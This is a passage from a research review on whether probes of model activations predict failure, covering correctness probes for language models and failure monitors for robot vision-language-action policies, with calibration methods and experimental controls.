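For programming, the linear probes scored from 0.67 to 0.91, but word frequencies alone scored up to 0.86. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 programming problems, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. It also removed the part of the activations that prompt length could predict linearly. This control is useful, but a short problem can be hard for other reasons.

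### The model's own limits, or hard questions?

If a probe detects a model's own limits, it should predict that model's success better from the model's own activations than from another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this. On mathematics, probes predicted success just as well from another model's activations. On factual questions, they did comparably well for two of the three models. A probe can therefore predict a model's success without access to that model's activations, probably because models tend to fail on the same questions.

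*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found something similar without probes. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on a broad set of exam questions. In one version of the test, the two models predicted Qwen's success about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. If each model had private knowledge of its own abilities that it could use for this task, it should have predicted its own success better than the other model did.

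These results weaken the conclusion that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues drew from their text classifier. Their probe transferred better than the classifier, but this could be because a language model's activations contain a better general measure of difficulty than the text summary does. They would need to train the same probe on another model's activations to rule this out.

Simple descriptions of the task can predict failure better than a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions that followed from a set of premises. When the researchers tested transfer, a baseline that used four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe that used activations from before the answer.

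Comparing two answers to the same question rules out most of these explanations, because the question's difficulty is the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with activations from the first part of each answer. Across different questions, features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did, but the activations still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The second result is better evidence of a signal specific to the model's own computation. However, this signal was measured after the model had begun to answer, so it can't show that the model recognised its limits from the question alone.

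### Failure probes for robots

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on demonstrations of robots doing tasks.

A policy is a network that chooses actions. A failure probe reads the policy's activations during an attempt, so it can use what has happened so far. *SAFE* (2025) introduced such a probe, which computes a failure score from the activations at each step. The probe learns from both successful and failed attempts, and one version uses an LSTM for memory. The paper tested it on OpenVLA and two versions of another VLA model, π₀, in simulation and on real robots.

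Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, developed a simpler monitor that trains only on successful attempts. If an attempt lasts *T* steps, the share of time remaining at step *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*. They trained a linear probe to read this share from the activations of π₀.₅, a later model in the same family. During a new attempt, the monitor calculates

lag = share remaining according to the probe − (1 − *t*/*μ*),

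where *μ* is the average length of a successful attempt. It raises the alarm when the lag exceeds a threshold. Suppose successful attempts take 100 steps on average. At step 40, about 0.60 of the task should remain. If the robot has dropped the object and the probe reads 0.85, the lag is 0.25.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this monitor and several others on 600 simulated attempts at six tasks. Half of the attempts were failures. To measure transfer, they trained the monitors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, using all 20 ways of dividing the six. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones.

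| Monitor | What it reads | All tasks in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | Activations | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| SAFE (MLP) | Activations | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| SAFE (LSTM) | Activations | 0.923 | 0.859 |
| FAIL-Detect | Unfamiliarity of activations | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| FIPER, image part | Unfamiliarity of images | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| FIPER, action part | Uncertainty in planned actions | 0.793 | 0.843 |

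The progress probe did almost as well on unseen tasks as on familiar ones. On unseen tasks with a real robot arm, it scored 0.81 at identifying individual failed moments, compared with 0.60 for the MLP version of SAFE. The results for single tasks are unreliable because each had only 20 attempts. For example, on pouring coffee beans, the progress probe scored 0.26 when it had trained on the task and 0.84 when it had not.

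The alarms often come late. With all six simulated tasks included in training and a 5% false-alarm rate, the progress probe had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through an attempt, 19% halfway through and 64% by the end. The LSTM version of SAFE was faster, detecting 11%, 37% and 72% at the same points. An alarm at the end can still trigger another attempt, but it comes too late to prevent damage such as a dropped cup.

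### Calibrating the alarm

A failure score needs a threshold to work as an alarm, and a fixed threshold can work badly when the setting changes, as happened with V-JEPA 2's prediction error. Robotics researchers often choose the threshold with conformal calibration. In a simple version, they collect successful attempts by the policy that the monitor didn't train on and record the highest score in each. With 99 such attempts and a target false-alarm rate of 15%, they set the threshold at the 85th lowest of these scores. If a new successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 15% chance of exceeding the threshold.

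This calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrate for both. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, uses an LSTM to read activations for the camera images and the instruction. They marked when each failure occurred and found that training on the steps before it improved early detection. Training on later steps can teach a monitor to recognise an object on the floor instead of the movements that make it fall.

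Podolinsky and colleagues look for a threshold *h* such that

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user chooses α, β and δ. Detection counts as early if the alarm sounds no later than the failure. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run where the method certified a threshold, compared with 57–71% of runs for other monitors. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of certified runs, compared with 0–21% for the other monitors.

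That is a large improvement, but the false-alarm target was still missed in at least 14% of those runs, and in 60% in the worst setting. The mathematical guarantee applies only when the calibration attempts resemble the new ones, so it is weakest on unfamiliar tasks, where a policy is most likely to fail.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the policy fails. If it fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts, a monitor that detects 64% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes will give 64 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about 59% of its alarms will be correct. If the policy fails only 10 times in 1,000, that share falls to about 11%.

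### A monitor that reads only the actions

Some of this information may be visible from outside the policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built a monitor that predicts failure from a robot's planned movements, without using activations or images. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. ActProbe measures how much the new plan disagrees with the old one where they overlap, and how large the planned movements are. A robot that repeatedly changes its plan or suddenly makes large corrections is more likely to fail. ActProbe also receives the elapsed time and a summary of the instruction. It raises an alarm when its highest failure score so far exceeds a conformal threshold.

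Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with SAFE after the first quarter of each attempt. Averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, ActProbe's AUROC was 0.76 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unseen ones, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for the MLP version of SAFE. Huang and colleagues suggest that activations mix the policy's behaviour with the appearance of the scene, so a probe can learn details that don't carry over to other tasks.

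In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, by contrast, their progress probe and SAFE both beat the action-uncertainty monitor on unseen tasks. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Bhardwaj and colleagues used a different action monitor and judged whole attempts. Together, the studies suggest that a failure probe should beat a good action-only monitor before researchers conclude that it detects anything hidden inside the policy.

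### When the instruction changes

A policy can also fail because it doesn't use information it has. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this by changing a robot's instruction while keeping the scene the same. They used two VLA models, π₀.₅ and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

The main test changed an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The milk was visible and within reach, and in simulation every substituted object also appeared in the training data. The table shows what the robots did, as a percentage of trials.

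| Policy | Setting | Went for new target | Completed task with new target | Went for old target | Completed task with old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | Simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π₀.₅ | Real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
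| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

With the original instructions, all four policies completed at least 98% of the simulated tasks in this set. They had mostly learned which object went with which scene, so the scores overstated how well they followed instructions.

Two other changes tested whether the policies ignored language altogether. One replaced the names of objects with random nouns, so an instruction might tell the robot to put a volcano in an umbrella. The other replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. In both cases, Jiang and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the original task. On the same set of tasks, π₀.₅ succeeded 98.2% of the time with the original instruction, 96.6% with random nouns and 64.9% with a random sentence. On a set of tasks with different goals, the figures were 98.0%, 81.5% and 11.7%. Language therefore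 affected what the policies did, especially when the goal varied, but it rarely determined which object they picked up.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations of π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7 to identify the object named in the new instruction. The probes were close to 100% accurate in simulation and on the real scenes, both before and after the policies' training on these tasks.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

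Together, the tests suggest that the policies fail mainly because the new target's name doesn't control which object they choose. The name is readable from the activations, so the main problem is probably not how the policies encode instructions. They also handle the objects well in scenes where those objects are the usual targets, so they probably don't need more practice with objects such as milk. Training on scenes that each appear with several different instructions should therefore help, and Jiang and colleagues recommend training and tests of this kind.

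However, the probe result shows only that the network hasn't erased the target's name, not that it has connected the name with the milk carton on the table. The probe read the average activations of the words in the instruction, and the instructions differed only in the name of the target, so a simple program that compared the words could also have identified the target every time. To test for that connection, researchers could look for the new target's position in the activations that produce the movements.

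Other evidence shows that the new instruction does reach this part of the network. Jiang and colleagues decoded intermediate versions of the planned actions and found that changing the target altered them. But they examined one successful attempt per model, and the size of the change doesn't show whether the plan moved towards the new target. They don't claim to have found the cause of the failure.

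Intervening on an internal signal can show whether a policy uses it. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) separated a policy's activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, and labelled features with concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "arm going down next". They then held individual features at a high value while the robot moved. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. For π₀.₅, a failure monitor that used the labelled features did as well as one that used all the activations (AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.988, respectively), with half the false alarms.

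These features could help distinguish two failures that look the same from outside. If a gripper closes too early, the policy may have represented the bowl in the wrong place, or it may have started closing the gripper before representing it as near the bowl. But the evidence that features influence the policy's actions is strongest for those that represent movements, so a feature labelled "gripper near the bowl" could be a by-product that the policy doesn't use.

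### Separating limits from unfamiliar or difficult inputs

The progress probe seems to detect more than unfamiliar scenes. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, the monitors that detect unfamiliarity did well when trained on all the tasks but dropped to between 0.63 and 0.67 on unseen ones, while the progress probe stayed at 0.90. However, the policy had trained on every task, including those new to the monitors, so the experiment didn't test whether the probe works when the policy itself faces a new task.

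Elapsed time may also explain part of the result. If successful attempts take 100 steps on average, the expected share remaining at step 150 is −0.5. The lag is then 0.5 even if the probe outputs zero, which indicates a finished task. A failed attempt that continues to the time limit could therefore trigger the alarm whatever the activations contain. Testing a monitor that uses only elapsed time would show how much of the result this explains.

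The clock can't fully explain the scores, because the same method scored differently with activations from different networks. In a separate comparison, the method scored 0.93 with π₀.₅ and 0.88 with PaliGemma, the image-and-text model from which π₀.₅ was built. PaliGemma doesn't control the robot, so most of the signal is probably available to any network that receives images of the scene. This resembles the finding that one language model's activations can predict another's success. The gap between the two scores may come from π₀.₅'s training on actions, as Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest.

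Better controls would separate success from familiarity and difficulty. For robots, researchers could include attempts that succeed in strange lighting and attempts that fail in ordinary scenes. A monitor that detects only unfamiliarity would misclassify both. For language models, they could use questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't, since difficulty common to both models can't predict which one will succeed.

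A more direct control changes what the system can do while keeping the input the same. Researchers could teach a language model the answers to half of the questions it gets wrong, without retraining the probe. The probe's scores should then rise more for those questions than for the others if it detects the model's own limits, but stay the same for both halves if it detects only how difficult the questions are.

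Jiang and colleagues' changed instructions would be a hard test for the robot monitors. When a robot asked for milk delivers ketchup instead, the scene is still familiar and the robot may move smoothly all the way to the basket. A progress probe could then indicate normal progress, and an action-only monitor could detect nothing unusual in the robot's plans.
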